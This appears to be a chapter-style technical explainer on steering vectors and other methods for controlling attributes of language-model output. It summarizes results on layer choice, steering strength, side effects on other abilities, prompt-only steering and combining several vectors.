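*Rank-1 representation fine-tuning*, or ReFT-r1, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It trains one vector, w, both to detect an attribute and to produce it. A token's detection score is h · w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the program averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to every activation. If four tokens score 4, 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, each activation gains 3w. The loss is the language-modelling loss above plus a penalty on the scores outside the top k, which are 1 and 0 in this example. The penalty pushes these scores towards zero, so that only a few relevant tokens score highly. After training, developers use w like any other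 steering vector. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high at steering as the difference of means, but lower than a written prompt.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

All the methods so far start from a chosen attribute. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from ordinary text without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few *features* out of many thousands:

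zᵢ = σ(h · eᵢ + bᵢ)

h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ + a constant vector

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of h and penalizes the use of many features at once. Each dᵢ is a possible steering vector. A language model describes each feature based on texts in which zᵢ is high. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers at Anthropic raised its value, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

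A developer can pick a feature from a published list in seconds, but only if someone has trained an autoencoder for the relevant layer of the model and the feature's description is accurate. Wu and colleagues point out that the automatic descriptions tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They also tried choosing features by how well each one separated labelled examples, but steering got slightly worse, so a feature that detects an attribute well isn't necessarily the one that produces it.

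### Task vectors: a prompt's examples in one activation

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model condenses such examples into a single activation. Their test has three steps:

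1. The model reads the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum →".
2. The program saves the activation of the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the *task vector*.
3. The model reads only "Corn →", and the program replaces the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one.

The unrelated query keeps information about corn out of the vector, and the second run contains no examples. If the model still answers "Yellow", the information about the task must have come from the vector.

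With a vector in place of examples, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples across 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With neither, they reached only 10% to 20% of that accuracy. When the prompt contained examples of putting verbs into the past tense but the program inserted the vector for -ing forms, the model wrote the -ing form 95% of the time. But all the answers were single tokens, so the experiments don't show that one activation can hold the style of a whole paragraph.

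*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and works like one typical example. That would explain why it suits simple mappings.

### Function vectors: the attention heads that carry the task

An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the activation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about the task. They built a *function vector* as follows:

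1. The model reads many prompts with correct examples, such as pairs of opposites. The program averages the output of every head at the last token.
2. The model reads prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot → tall, big → wet", which contain no consistent task.
3. The program replaces the output of one head with its average from step 1 and measures how much more likely the right answer becomes. It repeats this for every head.
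4. It averages these effects over many tasks and keeps the heads with the largest. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads out of 448.
5. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector.

In symbols, the effect in step 3 is

effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.35 when one head is replaced, that head's effect is 0.25. This measures a causal effect, whereas the averages in the basic recipe only show a difference.

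Todd and colleagues added the vector to the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten good examples.

| Model | What the program adds | After shuffled examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average of the whole activation | 79.5% | 9.5% |
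| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Whole activations did much better in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they replaced the old activation and didn't add to it.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English–French vector it wrote "tous les jours". The vector for opposites contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced it with one built to favour the same 100 words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

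A function vector seems to switch on an ability the model already has. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covered 12 tasks and six models and found that function vectors worked best on tasks a model could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. They produced the past tense 82% to 98% of the time.

### In-context vectors and what each kind suits

*In-context vectors* also condenses a few demonstrations into a vector, but it does so by contrasting paired texts, much as Panickssery and colleagues' method does. For detoxification, each pair consists of a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. The method runs the model on both, takes the differences between their activations and finds the main direction of these differences. It then adds the resulting vector at every layer and token position.

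Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tested both kinds of vector on the same tasks, mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat. Four tasks had one exact answer or a few (opposites, synonyms, capitals, and capital letters). The other two, detoxification and turning a negative review into a positive continuation, called for a change of tone. Function vectors did better on all four exact tasks, and in-context vectors on both changes of tone. Here are three of the results:

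| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalizing a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Positive sentiment | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

The last two figures for in-context vectors overstate their performance. They come from demonstrations in a question-and-answer format that badly damaged the text, with outputs such as "However, the law" repeated many times, and Brumley and colleagues didn't grade the most repetitive outputs. Plain pairs of sentences gave much more fluent text and somewhat weaker control, though still better control than function vectors gave. For capitalization, however, plain pairs had no effect (25.9%), and only the question-and-answer format worked.

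Brumley and colleagues explain the split by the number of attention heads involved. Function vectors worked well on tasks where the 20 most influential heads had a large combined effect, such as naming capitals. That effect was small for detoxification, so a vector built from a few heads misses most of the relevant activity. The broad difference between two sets of activations captures a change of tone, but it may not isolate the mechanism for finding a word's opposite.

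The researchers tried various strengths and numbers of demonstrations for in-context vectors, but used function vectors at their standard setting because stronger or weaker versions produced incoherent text. Function vectors did better on the exact tasks despite this uneven tuning, so that result is fairly secure. The result on changes of tone is less secure. Adding the function vector at two middle layers, later than usual, improved its performance on these tasks by up to 21%. In-context vectors also gave very different results for sentiment depending on which demonstrations went into them, and some stopped working when the question appeared in an ordinary sentence.

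Paired demonstrations are therefore the better starting point for most attribute control, which concerns tone, sentiment or style. Function vectors suit exact transformations such as translating a word or changing a verb's tense.

### Choosing the layer

Steering vectors usually work best when added at middle layers. In early layers, the model has not yet combined the meanings of the words. Tigges and colleagues traced the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" through GPT-2 Small and found that its value along the sentiment direction started negative and became positive several layers later. Near the end of the model, too few layers remain to act on the change. The effect of function vectors drops sharply there, which suggests that they work by triggering later computations rather than by directly raising the answer's logit.

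Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on test questions and found that their vectors worked best at the 13th of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat, and at the 14th or 15th of 40 in the larger version. Checking where the examples become separable takes less computation and can guide the choice of layer. In the smaller model, activations for refusing and complying overlapped at layer 9 and formed distinct clusters at layer 10. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that steering succeeded most often at the layers where their classifier was most accurate.

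The theory behind steering vectors does not yet explain why the middle layers work best. Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to the last layer, while in experiments the directions are clearest and steering is strongest in the middle.

### Choosing the positions and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it doesn't change how the model processes the prompt, and its influence doesn't fade as the answer grows. Function vectors are added at the last token of the prompt and, for longer answers, at each new token too. The position can be critical for vectors that represent a task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), these vectors worked almost only at the colon that introduces the answer.

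The obvious word may not be the best place to collect activations, because models also store the sentiment of a clause at neutral tokens such as commas. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell nearly half as much as when they deleted it at every token.

The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector. For example, adding (2, 0) at a strength of 0.5 is the same as adding (1, 0) at a strength of 1. Wu and colleagues therefore scale each vector to length 1 and multiply it by the highest value that the attribute reaches in a set of texts, so that a factor of 1 is roughly as strong as the attribute naturally gets. They try 14 factors for each attribute, choose the best on half of the test instructions and report results on the other half. The strength at which the text starts to suffer varies with the attribute, the layer and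 the model.

### What a vector saves

Ten examples of 30 tokens each in a prompt add 300 tokens to every request, or 300 million tokens over a million requests. Applying a steering vector at one layer of Llama 2 7B takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model itself needs roughly 14 billion operations per token. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

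If a service always uses the same examples, it can store their keys and values instead of processing them again, so replacing them with a vector saves less computation. But every new token must still attend to the stored examples, which also occupy memory and part of the model's maximum text length. The vector may also work less well than the examples. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither function vectors nor in-context vectors can yet replace examples in the prompt across all kinds of task.

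## Where steering vectors fail and what they cost

A steering vector is quick to make, but its strength has to be chosen carefully. The attribute barely shows if the strength is too low, and the text becomes inaccurate and then repetitive if it is too high. Some attributes hardly change at any strength, and others change mainly in the kind of text the vector's examples came from.

### Why a large vector damages text

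Strong steering damages summaries. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, give a likely reason: a large vector pushes activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. The model's later layers processed only activations within that range during training, so they have not learned to process the ones outside it.

Stronger steering leaves less of each activation's original content and makes different tokens' activations more alike. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. If the steering vector, multiplied by its strength, is s times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + s²) of its former size. If two tokens' activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0, adding this vector to both raises their similarity to s² / (1 + s²).

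| Length of the added vector, relative to the activation | Original content that remains | Similarity of two unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.96 |

In the last row, the later layers receive almost the same activation at every token, so they have little information from which to produce different words. This probably contributes to the repetition typical of strongly steered text. The ratios in the table compare lengths, so they aren't steering strengths.

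The program also adds the vector whether or not the attribute fits the text. When a prompt asks for a positive summary of an article about a plane crash, the model can summarize any good news in the article. With a steering vector for positive sentiment, the program adds the vector at the same strength even if the article contains no good news.

### Summaries that change the facts

Braun and colleagues tested these effects on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, each from at most 100 pairs of texts, and applied them at strengths between −5 and 5.

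All the attributes except toxicity responded in models of every size. GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries at each strength of the readability vector, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Steering strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
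| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

A strength of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as they would get, and strengths above 1 only did harm. In the other direction, a strength of −1 achieved most of the possible change with little harm. The useful range is narrow, since fluency halved between 1 and 2.

Steering damages the text in two stages. In the first, the model invents details that suit the attribute. One news article concerned the airline Finnair, which had denied flying over Ukraine and then had to admit that it did. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B reported the criticism that followed. With the positive-sentiment vector at 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A fluency score wouldn't reveal such errors. Sentiment vectors caused more inventions than readability vectors, presumably because a model can simplify its wording without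 changing what happened.

At higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the attribute. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality, so a vector is worthwhile only if it gives stronger control. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B on news articles:

| Measure | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the attribute | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
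|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| School grade needed to read the text, when aiming for simplicity | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

The vector clearly outperformed the prompt only for sentiment and topic, and only at strength 2, which lowers text quality. The comparison also favours vectors because the model is small, and larger models follow instructions better. Braun and colleagues found the two methods about equally strong in larger models.

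Combining a prompt with a steering vector worked better than either alone. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, where quality holds up well. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At high strengths, however, the combination damaged summaries more than the vector alone did.

Braun and colleagues also tried *conditional steering*. At each token, the program measures how far the activation lies along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one, and leaves the activation unchanged if it is already beyond the positive average. In the earlier two-number example, where the negative and positive averages were (0, 1) and (2, 1), an activation of (2.5, 1) would stay as it is and (0.5, 1) would get the full vector.

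On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but usually weakened control. For chat summaries, sentiment control was unchanged on average. For scientific papers, the vector lost part of its effect on sentiment and a larger part of its effect on readability. These effects often varied by as much as the average loss, so the experiment supports the idea but doesn't show that it improves the overall trade-off.

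### Side effects on other abilities

A steering vector can damage the text itself, as in the summaries, but it can also impair abilities unrelated to the attribute. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured eleven side effects of 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and was tested on up to 500 concepts.

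The eleven measures covered relevance to the request, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias and two aspects of safety. Yang and colleagues combined them into one average:

side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure j / range of measure j)

For example, a fall of 0.2 in fluency, which is scored from 0 to 2, counts as 0.10. An average of 0.10 means that the model's scores fell by 10% of each measure's range on average.

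Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by another language model also caused more side effects on average. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, learns how much to steer at each token and acts on every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

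Activation steering may still be useful when control matters more than quality. In one comparison on the larger model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 points, compared with 1.08 for the prompt. But it also lowered relevance to the request by 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the prompt. The difference of means did worse than the prompt on both measures, raising expression by 0.46 and lowering relevance by 0.38.

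Weighting the eleven measures equally is somewhat arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of these sets for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one, no other method beat the prompt on both expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, those shares fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about just one or two side effects may therefore find a vector that does better than the prompt.

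The choice of layer could also affect the result. All the single-layer methods steered layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model, later than usually works best. In the larger model, layer 20 is near the middle, and the prompt still did better.

Vectors trained for their effect generally had a better trade-off than those computed from averages or taken from a sparse autoencoder. Some weak vectors improved unrelated abilities, such as accuracy on knowledge questions, but reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues infer that the concepts behind these vectors overlap with those abilities inside the model. They also cite studies in which steering weakened models' safety behaviour.

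### Steering only the prompt

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, tried to limit such side effects by leaving the model alone while it writes. Their method, PrOSV (prompt-only steering vector), has three steps:

1. During training, the program adds a vector αv to the first two and last two tokens of each prompt. It adjusts both the direction v and the strength α to make example answers with the attribute more likely.
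2. In use, it adds the finished vector to the same four positions while the model reads the prompt.
3. The model then writes without further steering. Later tokens attend to the keys and values of the altered tokens, which carry the influence forward.

Training the strength together with the direction also avoids testing each finished vector at several strengths, which can take hundreds of generated answers per vector. But joint training works only with suitable starting values and learning rates. For activations of n numbers, Bao and colleagues start the entries of the direction v at about 1/√n and the strength α at a multiple of √n, so that their product doesn't depend on the model's width. With n = 2,500, the entries would start at about 0.02 and α at a multiple of 50. Developers tune these settings once for each layer of a model and reuse them for every attribute.

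Bao and colleagues compared PrOSV with vectors that were also jointly trained but added at every token, using Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench. Its overall score, from 0 to 2, combines expression of a concept, relevance and fluency. PrOSV scored 0.76 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.86 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.05 on Qwen2.5 32B, while the vectors added at every token scored 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92.

The difference was much larger on arithmetic word problems. The model received five solved examples and a new problem, about 1,000 tokens in all, while the program steered it towards an unrelated concept:

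| Model | Measure | No steering | Prompt | Vector at every token | PrOSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Correct answers | 79.0% | 61.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Concept expression (0 to 2) | – | 1.12 | 1.18 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 93.0% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Concept expression | – | 1.33 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Correct answers | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% |
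| Qwen2.5 32B | Concept expression | – | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

On the two Gemma models, PrOSV kept more accuracy partly because it steered less. The Qwen result is better evidence for the method, because both kinds of vector expressed the concept equally well, but accuracy was 78% with PrOSV and 7% with the other kind. The prompt still did better on both concept expression and accuracy.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the grading rather than from lost ability. When the concept concerned programming, models sometimes wrote code that would have computed the right answer, but the graders marked the code wrong.

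Halving the strength of the ordinary vectors also recovered much of the accuracy, to 75% on Gemma 2 9B and 82% on Qwen, slightly more than PrOSV kept. But the weakened vectors had little effect when a request told the model to avoid the concept, with overall scores of 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.58 and 0.71 for PrOSV. Such requests are an especially hard test, so these scores don't show how the two would compare on ordinary requests.

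Attention may explain why prompt-only steering does less harm. Bao and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B processed "How can I make a cake?" When a steering vector was added at every token, several attention heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. With PrOSV, attention stayed close to normal. They tested only one concept and one request, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

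The results also depend on which tokens are steered. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, steering the whole prompt gave the strongest concept expression (1.41) but an overall score of only 0.71. Steering only the first two and last two tokens gave a concept score of 1.14 and an overall score of 0.92. Steering more tokens therefore strengthened the concept but made the answers worse, even though neither method steered the tokens of the answer.

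PrOSV saves very little computation. Bao and colleagues calculate that it adds 37 times less computation than steering every token, but even steering every token adds almost none. A written instruction adds more. In their example for Llama 2 7B, a 100-token instruction before a 20-token request accounts for 84% of the computation for reading the prompt, though it adds only 0.4% to the computation for each new token.

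### Attributes that resist steering

Toxicity was the one attribute that Braun and colleagues couldn't reliably add to summaries. Although the vector captured the difference between toxic and harmless examples, toxicity barely changed at moderate strengths, and at high strengths the models mostly repeated toxic words instead of writing coherent summaries. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches a model not to write toxic text. Steering away from toxicity also had no measurable effect, because the ordinary summaries contained almost none.

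In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for a wider range of attributes and tested them on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors covered 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, emojis or the style of a screenplay. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that best expressed the preference while keeping average coherence to at least 75 out of 100, where possible.

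Even on the kind of questions that had produced the vectors, the results varied greatly:

| Among the ten best in both models | Among the ten worst in both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Style of a tweet |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person perspective |
| Formal tone | Questions and answers |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Words in capitals for emphasis | Screenplay |

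Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering vectors work best for common features of model output that affect the whole text, and worst for unconventional ones that matter only in certain places. Rhyme fits this account well, because it depends on the last word of each line, while a fixed vector pushes in the same direction at every word. The account doesn't fit rhetorical questions and capitals, which appear only here and there, or a third-person perspective, which affects the whole text. Results also depend on the model. Steering for emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia.

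Bao and colleagues found similar failures among narrow concepts. Their vectors scored at or near zero on some programming and mathematics concepts, such as the marks that end a comment in code. Such a mark has no natural place in the answer to most requests, and adding one would tend to make the answer less fluent or relevant.

### New tasks, languages and requests

A vector can lose much of its effect outside the setting where researchers made it. Subbiah and colleagues made their vectors from answers to simple questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails based on documents from several sources. Many preferences became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models. But the style of a tweet, which had been among the least successful on the original questions, became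 much stronger.

The new task probably doesn't explain all of this difference. GPT-4.1-mini rated the original answers and GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails, with different instructions and scales. The researchers also chose each vector's settings by how well they worked on questions from the original set, which tends to inflate the first score. Still, the experiment shows that results on easy questions are a poor guide to performance on real writing tasks.

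Changing the language tends to affect quality more than the attribute. Yang and colleagues tested vectors made from English examples on requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the changes they measured on Gemma 2 2B, on scales from 0 to 2, with the other four languages averaged:

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
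|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Steering with the difference of means produced the concept as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency each fell more than twice as much. A developer who checked only for the attribute would miss these losses. On the larger model, fluency fell less, but relevance still fell considerably more than in English.

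Braun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a vector's effect varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended. Long prompts weakened PrOSV on the Gemma models, as the arithmetic results show, perhaps because four altered tokens have little influence among a thousand.

Requests that forbid the attribute are an exception, because they weaken prompts more than vectors. When Bao and colleagues rewrote requests to rule out the concept, an instruction asking for it scored 0.08 to 0.13 overall. Vectors applied at every token scored 0.59 to 0.91, and PrOSV scored 0.43 to 0.71. The vectors' resistance to such requests is a clear advantage if the attribute must appear whatever the user writes, but a drawback if the user has a good reason to forbid it.

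### Several vectors at once

Writing preferences usually come in sets, such as an email that should be formal, alliterative and intensely emotional. Subbiah and colleagues compared ways of combining vectors, beginning with pairs. They could add the vectors after removing any overlap, apply each at its own layer, or average them, either at their individually chosen strengths or after scaling them to equal length. Scores run from 0 to 100:

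| Method | Qwen, average expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, average expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without the overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average at chosen strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

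Every method of combining vectors weakened the preferences, by 16 to 40 points compared with using each vector alone. Averaging at equal length kept the text coherent, but one preference often dominated the other. When four vectors were combined for summaries and emails, the text showed the preferences weakly or not at all under most methods. As more vectors were added, the text became more coherent with equal-length averaging and incoherent with the other methods.

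Much of this follows from averaging the vectors. If n vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other, their average contains only 1/n of each and has a length of 1/√n. With four vectors and the same overall strength, each preference is steered a quarter as strongly as before, and the total change to the activation is half as large, which makes the text more coherent.

Raising the overall strength fourfold would restore each preference's full contribution, but the combined vector would be twice as long as a single one. In the readability test by Braun and colleagues, raising the strength from 1 to 2 cut fluency from 0.93 to 0.45. Subbiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the overall strength whenever the number of vectors changes, which gives developers another setting to tune.

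## Setting the strength of an attribute and combining several

Most tests of attribute control check only whether a text has one attribute. Users often ask for more, such as a draft that is "slightly more formal" or an email that is formal, brief and optimistic. The first request requires a control with adjustable strength, and the second requires changing each attribute without affecting the others.

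### Degree words and numbers

A model may treat different words for degree as equivalent. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly more time on innovation" and had it set the percentage. Other prompts replaced "slightly" with one of nine other words. With "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", the model chose 50% every time. "Moderately" typically gave 45%, less than "slightly", and "drastically" gave 70%. The ten words produced only five typical values. When the prompt named an exact percentage, the model used it.

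These instructions gave no starting point, which makes "slightly more" hard to interpret. When Tabach added one, the choice of word mattered most at low starting values. Starting from 0%, strong words led to results about 40 points higher than weak ones, but starting from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. The experiment tested one small model on numbers, not prose, so it is only a reason for caution about words such as "slightly" in requests about style.

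Numbers work well for attributes measured as percentages, because 30% has an exact meaning, but less well for ratings such as "formality 3 out of 7", which don't define what text at each point on the scale looks like.

### A dial for one phrase in a prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a writing tool that turns phrases in a prompt into menus, switches and sliders. Menus and number fields simply rewrite the prompt, for example from "3 paragraphs" to "4 paragraphs". A slider for a word such as "funny" works on the logits. At each step, the model runs once with the phrase and once without it, and the program computes

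new log-probability = ln p₀ + λ (ln p₁ − ln p₀)

for every candidate token, then rescales. Here p₀ is the token's probability without the phrase and p₁ its probability with it. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at λ = 1 it works like an ordinary prompt, and higher values exaggerate it. The slider runs from 0 to 3. The formula resembles that of DExperts, with two prompts in place of two specially trained models.

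Suppose that an email can begin only with "Hi" or "Dear", and that "be formal" raises the probability of "Dear" from 20% to 50%. The odds of "Dear" rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so each unit of λ multiplies them by 4:

| λ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Dear" | 6% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The effect grows smoothly with the strength setting, but not in proportion to it. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 30 points, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 14.

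Zhang and colleagues compared the dial with numerical instructions such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3-8B. They tested 35 style attributes at seven levels each, alone or in sets of two or three. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 7, so with perfect control the rating would rise by one point per level.

| Attributes controlled at once | Rise per level, numerical instruction | Rise per level, dial |
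|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All tests | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The dial was clearly more responsive. However, the test varied λ from −10 to 10, far beyond the slider's own range, and the ratings covered only the strength of the attribute, not whether the text stayed fluent at the extremes.

Some attributes barely responded to the dial. It raised the rating for "tense" by 0.99 per level, but the rating for "friendly" by only 0.10. The instruction raised them by 0.10 and 0.34 respectively. The dial also failed for "generous" and "agreeable". This is possibly because the model already writes in a friendly way, so adding "be friendly" hardly changes its probabilities and the dial has little change to multiply.

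Zhang and colleagues didn't rate how much a text's other attributes changed when the user adjusted one. The nearest evidence comes from the tool's highlights, which mark words that an attribute made more or less likely. When the user moved an attribute's slider, its highlights correctly predicted 81.0% of the time whether a word's probability would rise or fall, compared with 60.8% when the user moved a different attribute's slider. The highlights are therefore fairly specific to their attribute, but the text can still change in other ways. In one example, a plain explanation of language models warned that they can produce incorrect or biased information, but all three playful versions left out the warning.

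Twelve people also used the tool to reproduce emails and explanations, each with four set preferences. On average, they met 3.61 of the four, compared with 3.31 using an ordinary chat. One participant had asked the chat to halve a text, but it kept only a fifth. The tool needs access to the logits. Generating each token takes two runs of the model plus one for every slider or switch, though the runs can happen in parallel.

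### A common scale for steering vectors

The strength of a steering vector is a number, but the same number can have very different effects with different vectors. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for each vector's useful range, working mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat. For a power-seeking vector, the effect levelled off at strengths below about −0.6, and peaked near 0.5 before declining. They relabelled these two strengths as −1 and +1.

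A program finds the range of useful strengths from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It looks for an interval that includes zero, gives close to the lowest and highest scores at its ends, and shows a steep rise between them. A setting of +1 then means the largest useful strength for that vector, though one attribute may still respond much more than another. The search doesn't measure fluency, so the range in which prose stays fluent could be narrower.

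Ogasawara and colleagues also tried *setting* an activation's position instead of pushing it by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + (t − u · h) u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and t is the target position along it. With u = (1, 0) and t = 2, the activations (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) both move to (2, 1). Ordinary steering would move them equally far and leave them 1 apart. The two approaches controlled behaviour about equally well, so the main benefit of setting a position is that t is easier to interpret.

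### What the program adds

A developer can combine attributes at the same places where a single control enters:

| Place | Combination |
|---|---|
| Logits | Base logits + Σ λₐ × (change in logits that attribute a causes) |
| Modules | Output of the frozen weight matrix + the modules' corrections |
| Activations | h + Σ αₖvₖ |
| Prompt | Several clauses, such as "be formal, brief and optimistic" |

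Only the method that uses pattern instructions in the prompt relies on the model to combine the attributes. Discriminators, added modules and steering vectors combine them with fixed arithmetic, which can fail when the attributes are related.

Adding the logarithms of two discriminators' scores multiplies the two estimated chances. Bayes' rule requires the chance that the finished text has *both* attributes, which equals the product only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. If "formal" and "funny" each have a chance of 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true chance could be anything from 0, if no formal continuation is funny, to 0.5, if every formal continuation is.

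*ORBIT* (2026) points out that when steering vectors are added together, longer ones dominate the sum unless a developer scales them all to the same length. Even then, the effect of each vector's strength depends on the strengths of the others if the vectors aren't at right angles.

### Two overlapping vectors

Suppose that a developer wants a chatbot to be warm without flattering the user. Let the warmth vector be w = (1, 0) and the flattery vector f = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. As a simple measure of each attribute, take the distance that the activation moves along its vector:

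| What the program adds | Change in warmth | Change in flattery | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −f | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| w − f | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.63 |
| w + f | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| 5w − 5f | 1 | −1 | 3.16 |

Adding warmth and subtracting flattery cancels four-fifths of each intended change. Adding both nearly doubles each change. The last row has exactly the effect the developer wanted, but its combined vector is more than three times as long as a single vector, and long vectors damage text. If w and f were at right angles, w − f would have the desired effect with a length of only 1.41.

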